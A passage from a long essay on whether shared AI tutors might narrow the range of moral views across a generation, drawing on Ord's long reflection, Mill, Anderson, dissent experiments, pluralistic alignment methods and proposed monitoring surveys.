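The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the proposal in *The Precipice* (2020), which divides humanity's task into three phases. The first is to reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse is low and stays low. *What is existential security* quotes his arithmetic. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a more than 90% chance of never suffering such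 a catastrophe.

Next, in the long reflection, people work out what kind of future would be best, and then they bring it about. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this reflection. In the passages that *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes, he hopes for a final answer but allows for different kinds. If moral questions have true answers, people might find them. If they don't, people might still converge on an answer under an ideal process of reflection. If even that fails, they would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, and in a note Ord discusses deals in which people with different worldviews divide up the galaxies.

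William MacAskill, who helped to popularise the idea, imagined 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) on the kind of world such a debate would need. He wants more cultural and intellectual diversity if possible, and fairly free migration, because people who move from one society to another give some evidence about which is better. He also wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the others.

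Ord explained the order of the phases to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He said that only people alive now can secure the future, but that they can leave the question of what an ideal world would be to the next generation. This is a good plan only if later people will be at least as fit to answer that question as people are today. Ord doesn't think that is a high standard, and he calls today's political discourse very poor. He says the reflection should aim for conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years.

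*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. If that's right, a generation with moral views as varied as today's could still fail at reflecting on long-term values, because variety is only one of the things it would need.

In his more recent work, MacAskill gives more weight to how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, he argues that improving such futures could be about as valuable as making survival more likely. In one of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse report that MacAskill now expects a surviving humanity to achieve 5% to 10% of the value it could, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

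Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the possible value, so the expected total is 8%. If a less capable generation of thinkers lowered the 10% to 7.5%, the expected total would fall to 6%, the same as if the chance of survival fell from 80% to 60%. Nobody knows whether a narrower range of moral views would have an effect anywhere near that large, but on these figures even a modest loss of judgment would greatly reduce the expected value.

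If the reflection lasts for centuries, lost variety has time to return. In the earlier example of children who inherit their parents' views, if the shared advice stopped, a cohort whose spread had fallen from 20 to 16 would have great-grandchildren with a spread of about 18.4. But a religious or moral tradition that had died out in the meantime would not come back just because people's views had become more varied again.

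Ord's long reflection would take several centuries, but a commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out that people mostly expect the future of advanced AI to be settled within a century or two. If that expectation is right, people who grew up with AI tutors may have to make some of the irreversible choices themselves.

### What Mill wanted dissenters for

Mill's *On Liberty* gives several reasons to value unpopular opinions. An unpopular opinion may be true, or it may be partly true and supply something the common opinion lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it hold the true opinion as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it, and may forget what it means.

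The last reason applies even when everyone is right. A cohort could learn from AI tutors that cruelty to animals is wrong without being able to explain why or recognise a new kind of cruelty. That would matter for long-term values, because the people reflecting on them would have to apply old principles to new situations.

Mill extended the argument from opinions to ways of life. He thought that while people are imperfect, they should try different "experiments of living" and find out in practice what each is worth. Few people's experiments, he wrote, would improve on established practice if others adopted them. So he valued variety mainly for its rare successes, which nobody can pick out in advance.

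Mill also thought people could become alike without government action. In *On Liberty* he complained that people of different classes "now read the same things, listen to the same things", and he blamed education, better transport and the growth of trade, none of which was meant to produce uniformity. He would have allowed state schools only as "one among many competing experiments". A thousand apps that run on the same model would be a poor substitute for those experiments, since the apps compete mainly on features and price.

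Mill's usual remedy was to stop people from silencing one another. That is less useful here because an AI tutor silences nobody. A view can disappear even in a country with perfect freedom of speech if children stop taking it up.

### How people came to see that slavery was wrong

Mill put a lot of trust in argument, but Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gives it a smaller role. Anderson (2015) studied the American movement to abolish slavery and concluded that traditional moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective. Almost everyone already knew they should treat others as they would wish to be treated, but a defender of slavery could answer that the rule required a master only to treat his slaves as he would want to be treated if he were a slave. In Anderson's view, social power biases moral judgment, so the people who gain from an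 arrangement are badly placed to see what is wrong with it.

Ending slavery also didn't settle what should replace it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after abolition as experiments in free labour. After full emancipation in Jamaica in 1838, many former slaves left the plantations to farm their own land when they could, and planters complained that they were idle. The freed people had a different idea of freedom, and Anderson argues that their disputes over the terms of work were critical in shaping how others understood freedom. She concludes that societies are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected can help design such experiments and interpret the results.

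Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a change in moral norms by the process that led to it. If people changed their norms because they had reduced a bias or learned from a new way of living, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. This lets her tell moral progress from mere change without assuming that today's values are right.

On this account, the variety that matters most comes from people's different positions in life, and a shared tutor can't remove those differences. A cleaner and her employer lead different lives even if they both use ChatGPT. But a cleaner who feels badly treated has to work out how to explain what is wrong. If she learns to explain it with the same few principles as her employer, she may leave out the part that he has never had to think about. AI can also help people object. A girl whose whole village thinks it is acceptable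 for fathers to beat their daughters could hear from a chatbot, for the first time, that it isn't.

Some victims can't object. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organise or strike. In future, people could design conscious computer programs that never complain, however badly they fare. People who don't yet exist can't speak up either. The long reflection would have to deal with many such questions, and would depend on outsiders to speak for others.

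*On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (Eric Schliesser, 2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill writes that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" who can put up with ridicule. MacAskill's model is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker. Lay once drove a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the slave-owning Quakers who sat near him. The Quakers disowned him. In 1758, the year before he died, the Quakers of Philadelphia decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.

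A moderate narrowing of views would not eliminate people like Lay. In the earlier example of the duty to help strangers, narrowing the spread from 20 to 16 removed nearly three quarters of the people above 90, but about 62 million would remain in a population of 10 billion. With a spread of 11.1, the lowest long-run figure in the earlier table, about 1.6 million would remain. The greater danger may be that fewer people would be willing to listen to them. Lay was an extremist, but a few other Quakers had condemned slavery before him, and the Quakers he shouted at shared his belief that God could speak through anyone.

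### Where reflection starts

Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with judgments they are confident about and look for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they change one or the other, and they continue until their principles and judgments agree.

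For example, a student believes lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding. She could give up her judgment about the murderer, but she decides to change the principle, so that lying is wrong unless it protects someone from serious harm. Then she thinks of a friend who wants her to hide his drug use from his parents. The new principle might allow this lie, but she is sure it would be wrong, so she has to revise again.

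Her result depends on the judgments she starts with. Someone who feels strongly that friends owe each other secrecy would revise the principle differently. Rawls later stressed a "wide" version of the method, in which people also consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. This makes the starting point matter less, but a person's first judgments still affect which arguments seem convincing.

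Suppose five moral outlooks are stable, meaning that someone who reflects will settle on whichever is closest to where they began. If a cohort's members start out evenly divided among the five, they will still disagree after reflecting. If shared advice in childhood has brought 90% of them close to the same outlook, that 90% will agree after reflecting. They may take this as strong evidence that they are right, although they agreed before they began to reflect.

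Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect that long reflection would by itself make people's moral views more varied. They compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. On this view, people agree as much as they do today partly because they have reflected so little.

If that is right, a narrow start hardly matters. Suppose reflection moves each person in an unrelated direction and adds 1,600 to the variance of their views, on a scale with no upper or lower limit. A cohort that starts with a standard deviation of 20 ends with 44.7, and one that starts with 16 ends with 43.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 1.6.

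Moral views would still vary if everyone used the same AI guide. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people relying on different AI advisers, trained in different ways. But most young people who use AI now rely on two or three providers, whose models tend to give the same kinds of reasons. AI's influence on people reflecting as adults may therefore matter more than its influence on them as children.

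### Dissenters who mean it

Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them". He said that if a truth had no opponents left, people should invent some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this substitute works.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation someone should receive. She saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group, but the researchers had prepared them. Two members agreed with her that the sum should be low, and a third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, though the dissenter's arguments were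 the same in both cases.

Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. Sincere dissent was better at making people think about the case in new ways.

Being told to argue a position seems to make dissent less effective, even when the dissenter believes the position. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether the devil's advocate had failed because nobody knew what that person really believed. They told some participants whether the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, and this time judged groups by the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissenters did better than every kind of devil's advocate, including one who really held the assigned view.

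In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a single challenger helps a group even if the challenger is wrong, because a majority's power lies in being unanimous. That is a reason to care whether anyone holds a view at all, as well as how many people do.

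These experiments measured what people thought of in one session, not whether groups reached better moral conclusions over years. They also predate chatbots, which complicate the result. Conlon and Schwardmann found that opposing sides moved closer together when ChatGPT raised more points against them. This is surprising because people dismiss a devil's advocate's objections, and they know that ChatGPT doesn't hold the views it argues for either. An AI may change people's answers without making them think more widely. Repeating Nemeth's experiment with an AI as the dissenter would test this.

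### When losing a view is no loss

Agreement is sometimes a sign of moral progress. Mill himself wrote that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that people no longer dispute. He thought this growing agreement was inevitable and necessary, and asked only that teachers find some way to keep the difficulties of each question vivid for their pupils.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that past agreement is weak evidence of progress. People judge history by modern values, so it naturally seems to them to have moved in the right direction. Liberal values might have spread because of historical accidents, such as who won the Second World War. They might also have spread because of industrial economies, in which case they may not keep spreading once AI has changed the economy again. Or people may have conformed to avoid conflict. In 1890, under heavy pressure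 from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended the Church's support for polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but it would be odd to treat their agreement as a moral discovery.

Taken too far, this reply would also cast doubt on the abolition of slavery. Anderson's test avoids that, because the agreement that slavery is wrong followed a long dispute in which enslaved people took part, and societies tried living without slavery. If a cohort came to agree about euthanasia mainly because its members had all asked the same model, the agreement would fail her test, even if it happened to be right.

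Some views are also better lost because they hurt people. If we kept racism alive so that everyone else could practise refuting it, its victims would bear the harm. Mill argued that anyone who wants to suppress an opinion assumes that they can't be mistaken, and people have been certain of terrible things. His argument works well for open questions but poorly where the harm is plain and the evidence overwhelming.

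The objection is a weaker defense of a shared AI adviser than it seems, because such an adviser removes good views along with bad ones. Parents and laws can target a particular view and leave the rest alone, but in the uptake model, advice at the average pulls people toward it from both extremes. In 1700, when most people took slavery for granted, it would have made the cruellest slaveholders milder and the few abolitionists more patient about ending slavery.

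#### Arguments that nobody holds

AI might also make human variety unnecessary as a source of ideas. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human and raise considerations that people might never think of. Each person could have AI simulate billions of reflections from different starting points. *For A Deep Reflection*, a defence of Ord's proposal, likewise predicts that superintelligent AI will improve the reflection.

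This serious objection may well defeat the claim that people are needed to invent moral arguments, but it is weaker against the rest of the case. The Golden Rule was available to slaveholders for centuries, yet abolition still needed people who felt its force and made trouble until others felt it too. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that people may have no interest in acting on the conclusions of open-ended reflection.

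People would also have to judge the AI's conclusions, and if they had all learned moral judgment from similar models, they would be likely to miss the same flaws.

### Whether reflection would ever end

Too much variety could prevent a settlement. The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this objection in October 2021, in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, as part of a wider attack on Ord's proposal. He argued that small choices by many people add up, and within a few decades often change a society in ways that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could stop it from ending, and it might go on forever.

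Hanson also quotes Stocker, who asks in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

One reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* is that people could keep making changes that are hard to reverse, as long as they avoided those that are impossible to reverse. But as noted in another comment, if a change counts as reversible no matter how hard it is to undo, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible. Defenders of the long reflection would therefore have to say how hard a change can be to undo before it should be avoided, and people with different values would probably disagree about that too.

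*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a protected society might become worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. Without such pressures, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe, or because believers shame everyone who doubts them. This makes Ord's premise harder to defend even without AI tutors, since the reflection itself could change the people doing it.

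People with different values can still reach a settlement if they can compromise. Suppose one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people and another wants to leave Earth and its wildlife as they are. Both could get nearly everything they want. Two groups that each want Earth to follow their own religion have much less to trade, even though their values may be more alike. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that partial agreement combined with such trades is a more plausible route to a very good future than full agreement. They warn that this route is vulnerable to threats, because a group could gain by threatening to do what others most fear.

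#### When cultures stop competing

Hanson doubts that people should pause to reflect, but he thinks the loss of variety between cultures is a huge problem. In *Our Big Oops* (February 2025), he describes culture as a product of natural selection. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. If one adopted harmful norms, famine, disease or war soon destroyed it and its neighbours took its place. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, which a global elite culture now dominates. Peace and wealth mean that cultures rarely die, so norms keep changing but little removes the bad ones.

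Hanson's main example is low fertility, which he thinks will eventually make population, the economy and innovation decline. He expects small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to take over. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their population has been doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate, there would be about 13 billion of them in 300 years.

Hanson's argument concerns norms that are hard for individuals to change alone, such as when people marry and what earns respect. AI tutors that gave the same advice in every country could make this problem worse by removing differences between cultures, even if people within each culture still disagreed. The evidence for a single world culture is mixed. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, though Hanson's claim about a world culture is mainly about elites.

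A bigger difficulty is that selection favours whatever helps a culture survive, which may be morally terrible. Societies that kept slaves and conquered their neighbours often did well. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill denies that faster growth or higher fertility makes a society morally superior. Hanson answers that a culture that dies out can't achieve any of its other goals. That shows that survival matters, but not that the cultures most likely to survive have the best values. His argument is still a good reason to preserve different ways of life, though survival is a poor method of choosing between them.

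### Moral truth, made values and a fair say

The value of moral variety also depends on what morality is. For example, whether creating extra happy people makes the world better would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to settle other galaxies. Suppose 30% of a cohort would have said it does, but only 10% say so after a childhood of advice from shared AI tutors.

If the question has a true answer, the minority's view is useful mainly because it helps people find it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the minority is right, and that a larger minority would raise the chance of people discovering this from 50% to 80%. That adds six percentage points to the chance of reaching the right answer. But if the minority is wrong, its arguments might still win people over. If a larger minority raised the chance of that by five percentage points, it would subtract four points overall, because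 there is an 80% chance that the minority is wrong. The net gain is two points. With other numbers a larger minority could do harm, and it would add very little once people knew the answer.

Some philosophers think there is no such truth and that people construct values through their attitudes and choices. If they are right, the 90% who say no aren't making a mistake, as long as they would still say no after careful reflection. Shared advice in childhood would have changed the right answer for them, so it is hard to call their answer less accurate. The findings on how groups cancel out errors would no longer apply in the same way, although people could still be wrong about facts or about what they would endorse on reflection.

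Variety would matter for other reasons. People often find out what they value by seeing somebody else live differently. A settlement might also bind later generations whose values had changed again. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if ethics comes down to what people like, he would expect disagreements that can't be resolved. A uniform cohort might not notice such a disagreement, because most of the people who would object would not have been born yet. It would agree more easily than a varied cohort, and could make the agreement permanent too soon.

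A third approach is to check whether everyone had a fair say. Anderson's own work is close to this, since she said in the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) that she takes a broadly contractualist view of what people owe one another. Contractualists judge moral rules by whether the people who must live under them could accept them. On this approach, a minority should have a voice even if its view is neither true nor useful to anyone else.

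In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill wants the future to have open-minded and "morally exploratory" values, although many people don't want to explore. Schliesser argues that really accepting moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded people and those who dislike moral risks. By this standard, a generation that AI tutors had made uniformly curious and tolerant would have lost some of its variety too. He also objects that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, are acting as humanity's legislators without asking for its consent.

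How much a shrinking minority loses would depend on the rules for dividing the galaxies. If each outlook's share matched its share of the population, the people who want more happy lives would get 10% of the galaxies instead of 30%. They would lose much less if every outlook had a guaranteed minimum or a veto, as long as some of them remained to use it. People would have no reason to complain about the smaller share if they had changed their minds after hearing both sides, but they would have a much stronger case if a company's product had steered them as children, before they had heard the other side.

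## Ways to keep a wide range of moral views

Anyone who wants to keep a wide range of views in a cohort can vary the AI's advice, reduce how much of it children take up, or fit it to each child. They can also leave the AI unchanged and strengthen the other influences on children. The table uses the uptake model to compare changes to the AI, for a cohort that starts with a spread of 20.

| What the AI does | Uptake | Spread afterwards |
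|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same advice | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| Gives advice that varies at random as much as the children's views do | 0.2 | 16.5 |
| Gives everyone the same advice, but children take up half as much | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| Gives each child the view of the child's own parents | 0.2 | 18.3 |
| Gives each child the child's own view | 0.2 | 20.0 |

### Varying the advice

Russo and colleagues, who found that models appeal to far fewer values than people do, also designed a remedy called dynamic moral profiling. It requires no new training, because it only changes the instructions that a model receives with each question. It has four steps:

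1. Count how often each of 60 values appears in people's explanations of their verdicts.
2. Estimate how often people use each value when they discuss a particular topic. The method assumes that a topic's frequencies follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1, centred on the overall frequencies. A number, α, sets how closely topics keep to those frequencies. The researchers used 10, which allows moderate differences.
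3. For each dilemma, draw a few values at random and give them weights that add up to 1, such as honesty 0.5, care 0.3 and harmony 0.2. Common values come up often and rare ones occasionally.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind, then repeat with a fresh draw for every person who judged it.

The best alternative the researchers tried, rotating among ten models, gave approval rates that differed from people's by an average of 22 percentage points. Dynamic moral profiling cut this difference to 8 points, an improvement of 64.3%. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. The variety of values, measured by entropy, rose by 13.1%, which closed about half of the gap between the models and people. The method may do less well on new dilemmas, because the researchers counted values across all the human answers in their dataset, apparently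 including answers to the dilemmas they tested it on.

Russo and colleagues also point out that their measure assumes people ask the same question many times, when they often get only one reply. Each child would hear one randomly chosen answer, and two friends might get opposite advice about the same quarrel. As the table shows, giving children random answers preserves hardly any more of the range of moral views than giving them all the same advice.

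Drawing the AI's answers from the full range of human views works better for reasons than for positions on a scale, because a child either adopts a reason or doesn't. Suppose one child in five adopts whatever reason the AI gives for condemning lying. If the AI always cites harm, the share of children who give some rarer reason falls from 1% to 0.8%. If the AI draws its reasons from the full human range, that share stays at 1%.

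#### Training on people who disagree

Providers could also train variety into the model, which researchers call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three versions. A model might set out all the reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as people in a given population do. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer advice that stresses autonomy and 40% prefer loyalty, the third kind of model would stress loyalty in 40% of its answers instead of almost none.

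This kind of training needs records of who prefers what. The PRISM dataset (2024) links about 1,500 people from 75 countries to their opinions of 21 models. Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Meta's researchers found that the usual way of collecting preferences misses much of the disagreement between people because the answers on offer are too similar. For example, a rater can't choose advice that stresses loyalty if neither answer mentions it. The researchers therefore had models write deliberately different answers.

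In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that the field has no reliable way to make models more varied and that the usual post-training makes them less so. Making a model choose its words more randomly produces incoherent text faster than it produces original ideas. He may be too pessimistic about instructions, since dynamic moral profiling widened the range of values and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by rewording their requests.

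Rios-Sialer also argues that variety has no meaning until someone decides which differences matter, and he wants the people affected to have a say in that decision. For moral advice, the decision is political. A model that copied the full range of human opinion would sometimes tell a girl that her brothers may decide whom she marries, but a provider that leaves such views out is choosing for everyone which moral views the model offers.

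#### More providers and national models

Adding more providers would probably help only a little. Rotating among ten models from six families reduced Russo and colleagues' gap to 22 points, from about 25 for the GPT models alone. New providers would have to train their models very differently to narrow the gap further.

Governments may want their own national models. In September 2025, for example, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology released an open model called Apertus, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. National models could keep countries different from one another, but they could also make the people within each country more alike.

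Suppose the two communities from the earlier example, with averages of 35 and 65, are countries, and each has a model that recommends that country's average. As in the example of local teachers, the spread across both countries falls only from 20 to 18.4. But the spread within each country falls from 13.2 to 10.6, the same fall as if both used one model. If the governments had their models recommend 20 in one country and 80 in the other, the combined spread would rise to 20.9, but the spread within each country would still be 10.6. Someone looking only at the combined figure would think moral views had become more varied, even though dissenters in both countries had fewer people who agreed with them.

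### Lowering uptake

Halving uptake would preserve more of the spread of moral views than giving advice that varied at random as much as the children's own views do. Nobody would have to decide which unusual views to promote. Two large providers have published rules consistent with reducing uptake.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a long document that the company uses in training to describe how it wants its model to behave. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give balanced information on political questions and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions". Where there is no moral consensus, Claude should try to present several perspectives. More broadly, they want AI to help people see more wisely "by their own lights".

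These rules still allow a good deal of influence. If a child asks Claude whether to forgive a friend, the child has solicited its opinion, and the question is hardly political. The constitution also accepts that people can reasonably rely on an AI's advice, as they rely on a good doctor's, provided that their trust depends on how reliable the AI is. Companies that build products on Claude can change the political defaults.

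OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an early 2025 version told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is now based on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

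Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that expresses much the same worry about long-term values. It warns against a model deciding for itself what a person wants deep down, or "what future society should choose". The model may mention consequences that a user has overlooked, for instance before they send an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

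#### Whether the rules work

Tests of these rules have mostly been about politics. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides. A Claude model graded whether each model treated both requests alike. It rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97% and GPT-5 in 89%.

An AI model with a high score can still greatly narrow the range of moral views, because in the uptake model moderate advice reduces the spread as much as one-sided advice does. A more useful test would check whether people who talk to an AI model stay as far apart in their views as people who don't. The two large experiments that measured this gave conflicting results.

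Refusing to give verdicts may also affect few conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues, but users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. They more often asked for information to help them decide, such as where a candidate stood. A model can influence them through what it includes in that information, even if it recommends nothing. Children asking about friends may want verdicts more often than adults asking about elections.

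A tutor that sets out several positions won't necessarily preserve the range of views either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, views converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing points, though that may be a good thing if people were learning.

A tutor could instead ask children what they think before it says anything. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. But it is meant for schoolwork, and a pupil who wants a quick answer can turn it off. An upset twelve-year-old might also leave a tutor that asked her three questions before offering any help, and switch to a chatbot that answered at once.

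Sometimes a child needs a direct answer. If a boy asks whether his uncle is allowed to hit him, a survey of perspectives would be a terrible reply. Making children less likely to adopt a tutor's views also weakens its good advice, including advice that would correct a prejudice everyone around the child shares. This approach makes most sense for questions on which thoughtful people still disagree, but they also disagree about which questions those are. Some parents would think it fair for a model to stay neutral on whether wives should obey their husbands, while others would be appalled.

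### Fitting the advice to the child or family

An AI tutor could also start from the values a child already has. Companies are building some of what this requires. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new subsection on using past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. Religious organisations can build their own products on existing models. Magisterium AI, for example, has used Catholic teaching to answer questions since 2023.

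Suppose an AI always gives each child the view of the child's parents, and parents' and children's views initially have a correlation of 0.5. With an uptake of 0.2, the spread of the children's views falls only to 18.3, but their correlation with their parents' views rises to about 0.65. Shared advice would have cut the spread to 16 and left the correlation at 0.5. The cohort keeps more variety under parental advice because each child moves toward their own parents' view.

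Fitting tutors to parents' values can harm individual children. A gay teenager in a strict religious family may badly need to hear that other people see his life differently, and a tutor fitted to his parents' values would also tell him they don't. A tutor fitted to his own values might tell him only what he already thinks. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, such assistants make people slower to revise their values.

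Parents have a strong claim to a say. They know their children, bear most of the responsibility for them, and have a prior right under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to choose their education. American courts have often agreed. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), it sided with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. These cases limit what governments can impose, but a parent could make a similar complaint about a company that millions of children consult.

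The opposing claims are the child's. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part in *Yoder*, thought the court should have asked the Amish children what they wanted. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the child will be entitled to make later. A child who has never heard a serious case for another way of life has lost some of those choices, even if nobody forbade them.

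These claims conflict less if parents can add to what a child hears but can't remove anything. A tutor might explain a Muslim family's view of charity in the family's own terms, mention that others disagree, and answer honestly if the child asks why. It could also tailor its practical advice to a child's circumstances without adopting anyone's moral judgments, much like the personalised advice that worked best in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation. Many parents would still object, since some want to keep certain ideas away from a young child altogether. Their objection is much stronger for a seven-year-old than for a sixteen-year-old.

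### Strengthening other influences

Schools can have pupils discuss moral questions with classmates who disagree. Unlike an AI tutor, a classmate believes the view she defends, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that hearing sincere disagreement makes people think more widely.

AI might help pupils prepare for group discussions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 1,173 American adults with a median age of 34. Each read about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to qualify for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others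 wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed their policy by text in groups of three.

The researchers scored each discussion for qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the typical video group. Writing alone produced no detectable improvement, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

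One weakness is that Google's Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so people might have learned a style of argument that the model rates highly. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, and they report good agreement.

The important result for the range of views is that disagreement shrank during discussion. The researchers measured the distance between the two most extreme members of each group, on a seven-point scale, just before and after the discussion. It fell by 0.37 points in the video groups, 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the chatbot groups. The groups with the best discussions therefore also converged the most. Li and colleagues report that each fall was statistically significant but report no test of the differences between them, so the ranking could be due to chance.

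The chatbot also affected people before they met their groups. About 30% of those who talked to it changed their answer on the scale during the seven minutes, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The chatbot offered no opinion of its own, so questions alone can change people's views. But by the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount, so the chatbot seems to have made some of the change happen earlier.

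Discussion is unlikely to preserve the range of pupils' views, since deliberative polls also narrowed opinion. But pupils who come to agree after hearing from people who disagree with them have better reason to trust the result than those who agree because they asked the same model. Discussion also gives pupils practice in answering objections, which Mill thought people needed even when they were right.

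This remedy works only while there are pupils who disagree. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot improved discussions only in groups whose members began on opposite sides, and one-sided groups had poorer discussions whatever they did beforehand. If 20% of pupils hold a minority view, 48% of randomly chosen groups of three include both sides, but this falls to 14% if only 5% of pupils hold it. Even then, a class of 30 would include both sides 79% of the time. Schools could also arrange discussions with pupils from another town, who are less likely to share the same assumptions.

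### What monitoring would take

Researchers can tell whether any of these remedies is needed, or works, only by measuring the range of views directly. The basic design is a survey that asks people of the same age the same moral questions every year or two. If researchers questioned 17-year-olds in 2027, 2029 and 2031, age could not explain the differences between cohorts. Events such as a war or a recession could, so the survey would also have to record which AI systems each person uses, how often, and for what.

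The sample has to be much larger than a survey of averages would need. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the standard error of the standard deviation is roughly the standard deviation divided by √(2*n*), where *n* is the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the standard deviation from 20 to 16, researchers would need about 160 people in each cohort. They would need about 3,000 to detect a fall from 20 to 19, which is about what present levels of advice-seeking might produce at an uptake of 0.2. To detect a view's share of support falling from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700. Comparing providers would require samples of this size for each provider's users.

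Random error in people's answers would hide some of the narrowing. If carelessness or misreading accounts for 100 of the 400 points of variance, and the spread of people's real views falls by a fifth, the measured spread falls from 20 to only 17.1 instead of 16. Asking some people the same questions again a few weeks later would show how much of the variation is error.

The survey should ask for reasons in people's own words, since reasons seem more likely than verdicts to become alike. Interviewers would have to collect them in person. Wu and Piper suspected paid online participants of using AI, as did Schaeffer and colleagues, and if teenagers filled in the survey with ChatGPT, their reasons would appear to have become more alike even if they hadn't. Researchers should also keep asking questions on which nearly everyone agrees, because dropping them, as the American survey did with interracial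 marriage, makes it impossible to see whether a rare view has disappeared or come back.

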